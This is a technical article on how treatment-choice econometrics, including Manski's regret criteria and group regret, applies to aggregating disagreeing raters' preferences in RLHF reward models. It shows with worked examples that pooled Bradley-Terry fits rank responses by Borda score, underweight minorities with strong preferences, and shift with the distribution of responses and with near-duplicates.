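# Treatment choice methods for aggregating the preferences of disagreeing raters in reward learning

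## Treatment choice and reward learning side by side

Treatment choice is a field of econometrics that studies how a decision maker should use data to choose a policy when people respond to it differently. The decision maker may be a physician, a judge or a government department, and the "treatment" may be a drug, a sentence or a training course. Reward learning is a step in building language models. Developers ask people, known as raters, to compare pairs of responses from a model. The developers then fit a scoring function to these comparisons and train the model to produce responses that score well. Raters often disagree, but the function gives each response a single score that has to represent all of them.

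Both fields turn many people's interests into one decision. Economists who study treatment choice first write down a welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's utility (a number for how good an option is for a person) into a single quantity to maximise. They then work out how much welfare a wrong choice could lose. Standard reward learning skips both steps. Developers fit one function to all the comparisons, and the fitting procedure determines how much weight each rater's preferences receive.

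Suppose, for example, that a chatbot can give response A or B to a prompt. For 70% of raters, A is better than B by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 30%, A is worse by 3 units. Most raters prefer A, but moving everyone from B to A changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who maximises average utility picks B.

### The planner's problem

*Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, by the economist Manski (2005), describes a planner who must assign one treatment from a finite list to each member of a population. Each person has a response function that gives the outcome they would have under each treatment. With two treatments, these potential outcomes are $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$. If a person receives treatment 1, we observe their $Y(1)$ but can never observe their $Y(0)$.

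The planner knows some covariates of each person, such as age or test results. A treatment rule maps these covariates to a treatment, or to a probability of each treatment. The planner can treat two people with the same covariates differently only by lottery. If the law forbids the use of race or gender, Manski leaves them out of the covariates on which the rule can depend.

Manski's planner is utilitarian and maximises mean welfare, where a person's welfare might be health minus the cost of the drug. The optimal rule gives each person the treatment with the highest mean welfare among people with the same covariates. The problem is hard because the planner does not know those means.

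Suppose a job centre's usual service, help with applications, gets 50% of clients into work within a year. Half the clients have a school diploma and half don't, and the rate is the same in both groups. A training course would raise the overall rate to 60%. It would get 80% of clients without a diploma into work, but only 40% of those with one, because it would take up months they would otherwise have spent applying for jobs.

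If welfare is the share of clients in work and cost is ignored, training nobody yields 50%, training everybody yields 60%, and training only those without a diploma yields 65%. Manski calls the 5-point gain from 60% to 65% the value of observing a covariate. This value is never negative, and it is positive only when the best treatment differs between covariate values. A job centre that is not allowed to ask about diplomas gets the best average result by training everybody, but diploma holders then do worse than they would with the usual service.

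*Leave No One Undermined* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2025) discusses a real example of this pattern, a randomised trial of mentoring for disadvantaged adolescents in Germany. Those of low socioeconomic status gained from the programme and those of higher status lost, but the average effect was positive. A planner who cannot condition on status, because doing so seems unfair or measuring it costs too much, would mentor everyone if only the average effect mattered.

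### Manski's proposal to judge rules by regret

The job centre does not know the 60% and has, at best, a sample. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, proposed choosing the whole procedure that leads from data to decision. Such a procedure, called a statistical treatment rule, is a function from the sample and the covariates to an allocation of treatments. The idea comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who argued in 1950 that a decision maker should choose the procedure before seeing the data and judge it by its average performance over all possible samples.

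That average depends on the true state of the world, which nobody knows, so the planner needs a way to compare rules across states. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski sets out three criteria. A Bayesian planner assigns probabilities to the states and chooses the rule with the highest expected welfare averaged over them. A maximin planner chooses the rule whose expected welfare in its worst state is highest. A minimax-regret planner computes how far each rule's expected welfare falls short of the best treatment's in each state, and chooses the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest.

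When the choice is between a status quo with known success rate α and an innovation with unknown success rate β, the regret of a rule in a given state is

$$|\beta-\alpha| \times (\text{expected share of people to whom the rule gives the worse treatment}).$$

To apply this formula to the job centre, suppose the centre sends ten randomly chosen clients on the course and will adopt it for everyone if more than five find work. If the true rate is 60%, the chance of more than five successes is 63%, so the centre wrongly rejects the course 37% of the time and its regret is 0.10 × 0.37, or 3.7 percentage points of employment. If the true rate is 40%, the centre wrongly adopts the course 17% of the time, and its regret is 1.7 points.

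Suppose instead that the centre follows statistical convention and adopts the course only if the result is significant at the 5% level, which requires at least nine successes out of ten. When the course is bad, this rule almost never errs. But when the true rate is 60%, the centre adopts the course less than 5% of the time, so its regret is about 9.5 points. If these two states are the only possible ones, the worst regret of the significance rule is more than twice that of the simple majority rule. Manski objects to hypothesis tests because they control the probability of one kind of error without accounting for the size of the loss from each error.

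The maximin criterion does worse still, because under it the job centre trains nobody as long as the course might be worse than the usual service, even if all ten clients in the trial find work. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) similarly proves that maximin rules keep the status quo whatever the data in problems where even unlimited data would not settle which treatment is better. Minimax regret does respond to evidence in the job centre's problem. Manski finds that when every value of β is possible, the minimax-regret rule is close to the obvious rule of adopting whichever treatment did better.

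Minimax regret has its own defects. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that it can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option nobody would choose may reverse the ranking of the others. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that, with continuous covariates and no assumption linking people with different covariate values, it can select a rule that ignores the data. Manski does not present it as the only reasonable criterion, and doubts that decision theorists will ever agree on one.

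### From pairwise comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure for training language models on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its three stages for statisticians.

Developers first take a model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. This gives a starting model that follows instructions reasonably well. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone there may be no single right answer. The next stage therefore uses an easier task, in which a rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one.

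The developers then fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response $y$ to a prompt a score. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising the sum of $\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response leaves the sum unchanged, and scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

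That sum does not record who made each comparison, so the result is a pooled reward model, a single function fitted to all raters' choices as if they came from one person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. When the disagreement is real, the fitting procedure becomes a voting rule related to the Borda count, although nobody chose it as a voting rule.

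In the last stage the developers train the model itself. A language model is a policy: it gives each possible response to a prompt a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another. The strength of the penalty is set by τ. Without it, training could push the policy towards strange responses that the reward model happens to overrate. If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$.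 Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the comparisons in one stage, without a separate reward model.

In the 70/30 example, if each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, a rater in the majority picks A with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and one in the minority with probability σ(−3) = 0.05. Over everyone, A wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the pooled reward model scores A above B by ln(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.10, although B has the higher average utility. If the starting model gives the two responses equal probability, the trained policy chooses A 53% of the time with τ = 1, 74% with τ = 0.1, and more than 99% with τ = 0.02. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a weak penalty lets policy training magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

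### How far human comparisons still shape deployed models

Laboratories still collect human comparisons, but they now train on many other kinds of data as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data, instruction-tuning data and reinforcement learning data among the material for post-training (the stages after text prediction). It also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety mitigations. The critic is presumably another model.

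Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, mentions crowd workers engaged through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". But the stated aim of post-training is behaviour that fits the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic (2026) gives the same aim for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which it released in September and October 2026, and lists data from users among the training material.

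The training sections of these documents omit the number of comparisons, the raters' views and the weight given to human preferences relative to everything else. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a flaw in pooled reward models matters for a given product. It probably matters little in mathematics or coding, where a program can check answers and developers can reward correct ones directly. Disagreement between raters matters more on questions of tone, politics, caution or taste, where no program can check the answer.

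A written constitution does not remove the aggregation problem either. Halpern and colleagues observe that people still have to agree on the principles and decide what happens when those principles conflict, which requires aggregating their preferences about the principles.

### The correspondence

Published work already connects some concepts in the two fields. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as a covariate and the response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, matches the policy under study with what medical statisticians call a treatment regime. Rawat also matches an earlier policy's probability of taking an action with the propensity score, the probability that a person in the data received a given treatment.

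The rows about raters in the table below go further and rest on an analogy with work by Kitagawa and colleagues, who distinguish the rich covariates $X$ that researchers record in a trial from the smaller set $W$ that a rule may use later. That work concerns social programmes and medicine and does not involve fitting a reward model.

| Treatment choice | Reward learning | Basis for the match |
| --- | --- | --- |
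| Treatment | Response | Actions as treatments, in Rawat |
| Treatment rule | Policy | Rawat |
| Covariates a rule may use ($W$) | Prompt, including the earlier conversation | Liu and colleagues |
| Propensity score | Probability that the earlier model produced the response | Rawat |
| Treated person | Rater | Analogy |
| Covariates a rule may not use (the rest of $X$) | Rater type | Analogy |
| Welfare of a person under a treatment | Rater's utility from a response | Analogy |
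| Data from a trial | Pairwise comparisons | Analogy, and a loose one |

A rater type is a group of raters who share a utility function, whether or not anyone can observe the group. The 70/30 example has two types. A deployed model receives the prompt but usually not the type of the person who wrote it, much like the job centre that is not allowed to ask about diplomas. The comparison is not always exact, because a prompt may reveal a lot about its author, and a product that stores data about its users may be able to infer their type. The type then becomes one of the covariates that the policy can use.

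### Where the correspondence breaks

A trial of job training measures whether people found work, whereas a comparison in reward learning records only which response a rater chose. A rater who would lose 3 units from A and one who would lose 0.1 may both choose B, and their choices count equally. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with more at stake chooses more consistently, so repeated answers from raters of a known type would give information about the size of their gains and losses. Pooling single choices across raters loses most of that information.

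Preference data have one advantage over trial data, which is that each rater reads both responses. In a trial, each person receives only one treatment, so the researcher never learns what the other would have done for that person. If a trial could measure utility in the 70/30 example, it would yield the average effect of −0.2 but could not by itself show that 70% of people gain. Comparisons by raters who always chose what was best for them would show that 70% gain, but would not reveal the average effect. Nearly all treatment choice methods start from estimates of average outcomes, which ordinary preference data lack, so researchers cannot apply these methods to preference data just by relabelling the columns.

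The people in the data may also differ from the people the system will serve. Manski assumes that the study population has the same distribution as the population to be treated, and calls this assumption often optimistic. It is even less plausible in reward learning, where crowd workers judge responses to prompts they may never have cared about, on behalf of users who may live elsewhere and want other things. Even perfectly representative raters judge a response when they read it, but its effect on a user comes later, for example when the user follows bad medical advice. A response can also affect third parties, which Manski rules out by assuming that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

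Treatment choice and reward learning also differ in two more technical ways. Manski's planner chooses from a short list of treatments, but a language model can produce an effectively endless set of responses, so the reward model must estimate scores for responses that no rater has seen. The drift penalty also does not belong in a planner's welfare function, because it is used to keep training stable and guard against errors in the reward model, not because anyone values resemblance to the starting model. With this penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective generally does not maximise average reward, let alone average welfare.

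### Sampling, ambiguity and group regret

"Regret" always means welfare lost relative to some better choice, but papers in this literature use different choices for the comparison. Three meanings need separate names, because reducing one kind of regret does nothing to reduce another.

Sampling regret is the expected welfare lost because the decision maker learned the rule from a finite sample. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, write it as

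$$\mathbb{E}\big[W^*_{\mathcal G}-W(\hat G)\big],$$

where $\hat G$ is the rule learned from the data, $W^*_{\mathcal G}$ is the highest welfare that any rule in the permitted class $\mathcal G$ can reach, and the expectation runs over possible samples. The 3.7 points that the job centre loses by relying on ten clients are sampling regret. With ten thousand clients the figure would be practically zero. Note that the benchmark is the best permitted rule. If the law rules out diplomas, the centre's failure to use them is no part of its sampling regret.

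Ambiguity regret is the welfare that an action loses in one of the states of the world that the data cannot rule out. Suppose the job centre runs an enormous trial but cannot trace a fifth of the trainees afterwards. Of those it traces, 60% are in work. The true rate is 48% if none of the missing trainees found work and 68% if all of them did. The usual service gets 50% into work, so training everybody could lose up to 2 percentage points and training nobody could lose up to 18. A bigger trial with the same share of missing trainees would not change either number. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) uses regret in this sense, scoring each policy by its largest loss over all values of a quantity that the data only confine to an interval. Preference data leave a similar gap whenever they show who prefers A but not by how much.

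Group regret is what a group loses under the common policy compared with the policy that is best for that group. Kitagawa and colleagues define it, for people with full covariates $x$ under a rule δ that gives the treatment to a fraction δ(w) of those with usable covariates $w$, as

$$\tau(x)\,\big[\mathbf 1\{\tau(x)\ge 0\}-\delta(w)\big],$$

where τ(x) is the average effect of the treatment in that group (unrelated to the τ of the drift penalty) and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the effect is positive or zero and 0 otherwise. Under "train everybody", clients without a diploma have a group regret of zero and diploma holders one of 10 points. In the chatbot example a policy that always gives A leaves the majority with no regret and the minority with a regret of 3. Always giving B leaves the majority with 1 and the minority with none.

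Perfect knowledge of every utility would not shrink these numbers, since they come from serving different people with one policy. Manski's formula covers both sampling regret and ambiguity regret, because a state of the world determines both how well each treatment works and which samples are likely. It does not cover group regret. A planner who knows the state exactly and chooses the rule with the highest mean welfare has no regret in Manski's sense, but can still leave one group far worse off than it could have been. In the German mentoring data, Kitagawa and colleagues calculate that treating everyone gives the low-status group a regret of 0 and the higher-status group a regret of 0.22 on an index of labour market prospects, for a mean regret of 0.12. Treating a random 82% instead brings the two groups' regrets closer, to 0.12 and 0.18, but raises the mean to 0.15.

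## Finding out whose preferences a pooled reward model favours

Any single policy for all groups leaves some group with regret, and the rule developers use to combine preferences determines which group. For a pooled reward model, one can derive that rule from the training objective with a short calculation.

The calculation is easiest in an idealised case. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the developers have unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give every response any score it likes, whatever the scores of the others. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developers draw the responses that raters compare, and let $p(y\succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers $y$ to $z$. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means minimising

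$$L(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[\,p(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\,\big].$$

### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

The score of a response $y$ enters the loss through every pair that contains $y$. Collecting those terms gives the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-p(y\succ z)\,\big].$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response that appears in the data, so

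$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\,p(y\succ z)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,[\,\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\,].$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, the probability that a random rater prefers $y$ to a random alternative. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of this win rate. The model therefore matches each response's overall win rate exactly, although it may get the win rates of individual pairs wrong.

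Let $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is the same for all responses, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. The Borda score of $y$ equals $f(r(y))$, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the middle equation back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF. They count a rater's type as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. Instructions to raters can be hidden context too. Raters chose the more helpful response in one part of a public Anthropic dataset and the less harmful one in another. A reward model fitted to both parts combines the two instructions by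 Borda score, just as it would combine the preferences of two groups of people.

The result holds under two common variations. Developers often add a penalty on large scores, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a term $\lambda r(y)$ to the right side of the equation, so that side still increases with $r(y)$. The other variation is direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method raises the probabilities of responses, relative to the starting model, in the order of their Borda scores.

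*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which Borda scores and majority rule pick different winners. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue wins under majority rule because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. A colour's Borda score is the number of rivals each person ranks below it, added up over all five people, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red scores highest because it beats green by five votes to none, while blue beats green only narrowly. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability. Critics of Borda scoring object that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

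Borda scores can also differ from average utility, and this difference matters more for welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

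### What changes in a real reward model

In practice, a reward model's scores cannot be set independently, because one set of parameters produces all of them. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that no rater has seen, but it also weakens the theorem. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the response. In some populations, every rater prefers one response to another, but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. This can happen because the parameters are fitted to all pairs at once, and ranking a unanimous pair wrongly can improve the predictions for many others. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer classes of reward model.

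A pooled reward model therefore approximates the Borda ranking when it has plenty of data and flexibility. With less of either, the model may fail to respect even unanimous preferences, which the exact Borda ranking always respects.

### Majority-vote labels give a different rule

Some developers ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority votes as noise. The derivation above still applies, but every $p(y\succ z)$ is now 1 or 0. The average over alternatives becomes the share of alternatives that a response beats by majority vote, so responses are ranked by the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so using majority labels moves blue from second place to first.

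In the 70/30 chatbot example, labelling by majority vote makes the problem worse by exaggerating a small majority, although paying for more votes per label would normally improve data quality. If three randomly drawn raters vote on each label, A's share of wins rises from 52.6% to 53.9%, and with 101 raters it reaches about 70%. The gap between the fitted scores of A and B grows from 0.10 to 0.16 with three raters and 0.85 with 101, though no rater's utility has changed.

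*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This fits the derivation, because one label per pair also makes every observed win rate 0 or 1. But each majority then consists of one evaluator, so the guarantee seems to apply to the recorded labels rather than the population. Comparisons of language model responses usually have a single label, because nearly every comparison uses newly generated responses. A reward model that generalises well will treat many similar pairs with single labels much like one pair with many labels, which probably brings it back towards the Borda ranking.

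### However much the minority loses, A still wins

With only two responses, the Borda ranking reduces to a simple question: does A win more than half of the comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use this case to show how far the pooled verdict can be from average utility. Let the minority's loss be $M$ instead of 3. A random rater prefers A with probability

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-M).$$

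| Minority's loss $M$ | Change in average utility from choosing A over B | A's win rate | Fitted score of A minus that of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Majority raters choosing A account for 0.7 × 0.731, or 51.2%, of all comparisons. When $M$ is 3, minority raters already choose B 95% of the time, so a greater loss can only shift their remaining 5% to B. A therefore stays ahead however large their loss.

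The 70% majority is just above the 68.4% needed for the pooled model to prefer A whatever the value of $M$. A is better on average only if the majority's share exceeds $M/(1+M)$, which is 75% when $M$ is 3 and 91% when $M$ is 10. When the share falls between these two thresholds, the pooled model picks the response with the lower average utility, and this range widens as the minority's loss grows. Shirali and colleagues give a more lopsided case in which 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive response wins 56% of comparisons, although its average utility is lower.

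The pooled model would get the answer right if raters' choices were noisier. Suppose both stakes are halved relative to the noise, so that the majority gains 0.5 from A and the minority loses 1.5. A then wins only 49.0% of comparisons, and the pooled model prefers B. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so small gains and losses change the win rate almost in proportion to their size, and averaging win rates is almost the same as averaging utilities. The curve flattens further from zero, so larger gains and losses change the win rate less than proportionally. If raters always chose what was better for them, A would win 70% of comparisons and the fit would be a plain majority vote.

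More careful raters can therefore make a pooled reward model worse at maximising average utility. Halpern and colleagues report distortion bounds that also suggest this, since the worst-case loss of welfare grows as choices become less noisy.

### The weights on different raters

With many responses, it helps to ask how much a unit of each rater's utility counts in the fit. Aouad and colleagues answer this for utilities that are linear in features of the response. Each rater has a vector β of utility slopes, which describe how much that person's utility changes with each feature. Let $X$ be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. The rater then prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(X^\top\beta)$. The pooled fit looks for a single vector $\hat\beta$ that accounts for everyone's choices, and its first-order condition is

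$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\beta)\,X\big]=\mathbb{E}_{X,\beta}\big[\sigma(X^\top\beta)\,X\big].$$

If $X$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma allows us to replace $\mathbb{E}[g(X)X]$ by $\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X)]$ for any smooth function $g$. Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

$$\hat\beta\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big].$$

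A planner who maximises average utility would use $\mathbb{E}[\beta]$, which weights everyone equally. The pooled fit instead multiplies each person's slopes by $w(\beta)$, which economists call a welfare weight. Because $\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, this weight equals the average variance of the rater's choices. It is highest, at 0.25, when the rater is always equally likely to choose either response, and falls towards zero as their choices become more predictable.

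To apply this to the chatbot, suppose that responses differ only in bluntness, and that the difference in bluntness within a pair has a standard normal distribution. Each extra unit of bluntness is worth 1 to the majority and −3 to the minority, so a response A that is one unit blunter than B gives the original gains and losses.

| | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility slope β | 1 | −3 |
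| Share of raters | 70% | 30% |
| Weight $w(\beta)$ in the pooled fit | 0.207 | 0.115 |
| Share of the total weight | 81% | 19% |

The pooled fit counts a unit of utility for a minority rater a little over half as much as a unit for a majority rater. With equal weights, the average slope is −0.2, so blunter responses lower average utility. With the pooled fit's weights, the slope is about +0.23, so the reward model gives blunter responses higher scores. The slope would turn negative if the minority had more than 25% of the total weight. The minority makes up 30% of raters but receives 19% of the weight.

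Aouad and colleagues also state that $w(\beta)\beta$ tends to zero as preferences become stronger, so that the raters who care most lose all influence. This looks like a mistake. In the example with one feature, the weight does tend to zero, but the product of weight and slope rises from 0.21 at a slope of 1 to 0.34 at a slope of 3 and then levels off near 0.40. Raters with extreme preferences therefore keep some influence, but they gain almost none as their preferences become stronger still. This matches the table of minority losses above, where A's win rate stops falling at 51.2%.

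The weights also depend on which pairs the developers show to raters. If the typical difference in bluntness within a pair is 0.4 units instead of 1, the two weights become 0.241 and 0.194, and the pooled slope turns slightly negative, which is the right sign. Raters are less certain about similar responses, so their choices vary more and the weights move closer together. However, the reward model must extrapolate from small differences to large ones, which is reliable only if utilities are linear.

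Aouad and colleagues measured the distortion outside toy examples by simulating 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each simulated person, drew comparisons from these functions and trained a pooled model on those comparisons. The pooled model ordered about 12% of the pairs differently from the group's average utility, and 18% when the researchers increased the variance of utilities between people twelvefold. Some of this error must come from the limited sample, but the sign estimator, a method the same researchers designed for disagreeing raters, made fewer errors on the same data, so a good part comes from the pooling itself. Real raters may disagree more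 or less than these simulated people did.

### The ranking depends on what else was in the data

A Borda score measures how a response does against the alternatives in the dataset, so their distribution $D$ affects the ranking even with unlimited data, although $D$ has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. In a trial with several treatments, by contrast, giving more people the third treatment does not change the true difference in average outcomes between the first two.

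Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large types of rater and three responses.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utility for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response $y_2$ has the highest average utility and beats $y_1$ in a direct comparison, but only by 50.2% to 49.8%. $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5% of the time, while $y_2$ beats it only 52.0% of the time. When $y_3$ is rare, the direct comparison decides the ranking and $y_2$ comes first, but when $y_3$ is more common, $y_1$ overtakes $y_2$ because it beats $y_3$ more often. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally frequent, raising the share of $y_3$ from 2% to 4% reverses the order.

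The third response can change the ranking without being anyone's favourite. In another of their examples, the dataset at first contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, with the same utilities as before, and the pooled fit ranks $y_2$ first. Adding a response with utility 2 for both types puts $y_1$ ahead, with a Borda score of 0.62 against 0.55 for $y_2$. The pooled fit therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Chernoff found the same defect in minimax regret.

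To find out how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They sorted respondents into three types by political leaning: Republican, Democratic, or neither. To infer each group's utilities from the answers its members picked, they assumed that the share of a group choosing an answer is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the group's utility from that answer. This extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. They used these utilities to calculate how often each answer would beat each other answer, and then the Borda ranking under any given distribution of alternatives.

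They started from a distribution in which all answers to a question are equally common and searched for the smallest change that would alter the ranking while keeping every answer in the data. Such a change exists for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 of those it can replace the top answer. In half of the cases, a total variation distance of less than 0.23 was enough, meaning that less than 0.23 of the probability had to move from some answers to others. With four answers at 25% each, a shift of 0.23 could mean raising one to 48% at the expense of the rest. Datasets that nobody has deliberately balanced could easily be that uneven.

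One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all answers are equally common, the Borda ranking puts "not too likely" first, although each group ranks it second or third. Average utility is highest for "not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans. Changing the distribution by 0.2 is enough to alter the Borda ranking's top answer.

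The Pew test shows that the rankings are fragile under a realistic pattern of disagreement, but its data are very different from chatbot responses. People who say they are unlikely to buy an electric car are describing their own plans, and may not care what answer anyone else receives. The three types are also crude, and people within each type disagree. Shirali and colleagues add that the Borda ranking agrees with average utility for most questions. They suggest this is because the groups often gave similar answers, in which case pooling does little harm.

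### Near-duplicate responses

Language models tend to produce the same answer many times in slightly different words, and this changes $D$ without any decision by the developers. In the colour example, if red is replaced with four shades that nobody can tell apart, people choose between those shades at random. Each shade of red then scores 2.5 against each of the other three, 5 against green and 2 against blue, for a total of 14.5. Blue scores 3 against each of the five other colours, for a total of 15, and moves into first place because its narrow win over red now counts four times instead of once.

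Voting theorists call a rule that avoids this problem "independent of clones". Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response very similar to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and hardly changes the scores of the other responses. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit, with its penalty on large scores, lacks this property. The proof assumes enough comparisons to know every pair's true win rate, so collecting more data would not solve the problem.

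The researchers also ran a small experiment with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained one reward model on a dataset without extra near-duplicates and another on a dataset with them. On average, the first model scored descriptions about romance highest, while the second scored those about art highest.

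To correct for near-duplicate responses, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other response in the data. They measure closeness by the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two near-duplicates therefore split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, and in the Paris experiment its scores stayed about the same when they added near-duplicates.

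The weighted fit still ranks responses by a win rate, which is a kind of Borda score, but it replaces the distribution of responses in the dataset with an even spread over the embedding space. This is more stable, but there is no particular reason to expect it to bring the ranking closer to average utility. Halpern and colleagues observe that the result also depends on the choice of embedding and distance, so developers must decide which responses count as similar. Procaccia and colleagues do not claim to know how common the problem is in real datasets, and they concede that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics.

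### Checking an existing dataset

Developers could run the sampling test that Shirali and colleagues applied to the Pew surveys on their own comparisons. They could do this with anonymous data and without knowing rater types, because a Borda score under any distribution of alternatives depends only on pooled win rates. For each pair of responses, a linear programme finds the smallest change in the distribution that reverses their order. If a small change is enough, developers have little reason to trust that part of the ranking. The main obstacle is that most responses appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses into clusters, so that each cluster has enough comparisons to estimate a win rate.

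As another check, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that something outside the model's input, such as the rater's identity, affects the choices. On the Anthropic data described above, the method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels for which part of the data each comparison came from. It can show where people disagree, but not which group the pooled model disfavours.

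Neither check can show whether the pooled ranking agrees with average utility. If every rater gained 0.10 from A, A would win the same share of comparisons as in the chatbot example, but choosing it would be right. Anonymous single comparisons of A and B look exactly the same in both populations.

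## Collecting comparisons that can reveal average welfare

Developers have to collect different data to tell these two populations apart. This is harder than in the chatbot example, where every rater is assumed to know what they want and report it with a little random error. Real raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to their utilities.

### Why raters disagree

HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 12,000 pairs of responses, has scores from three to five annotators for each pair. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the annotators disagreed about which response was better in 24% of pairs, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference.

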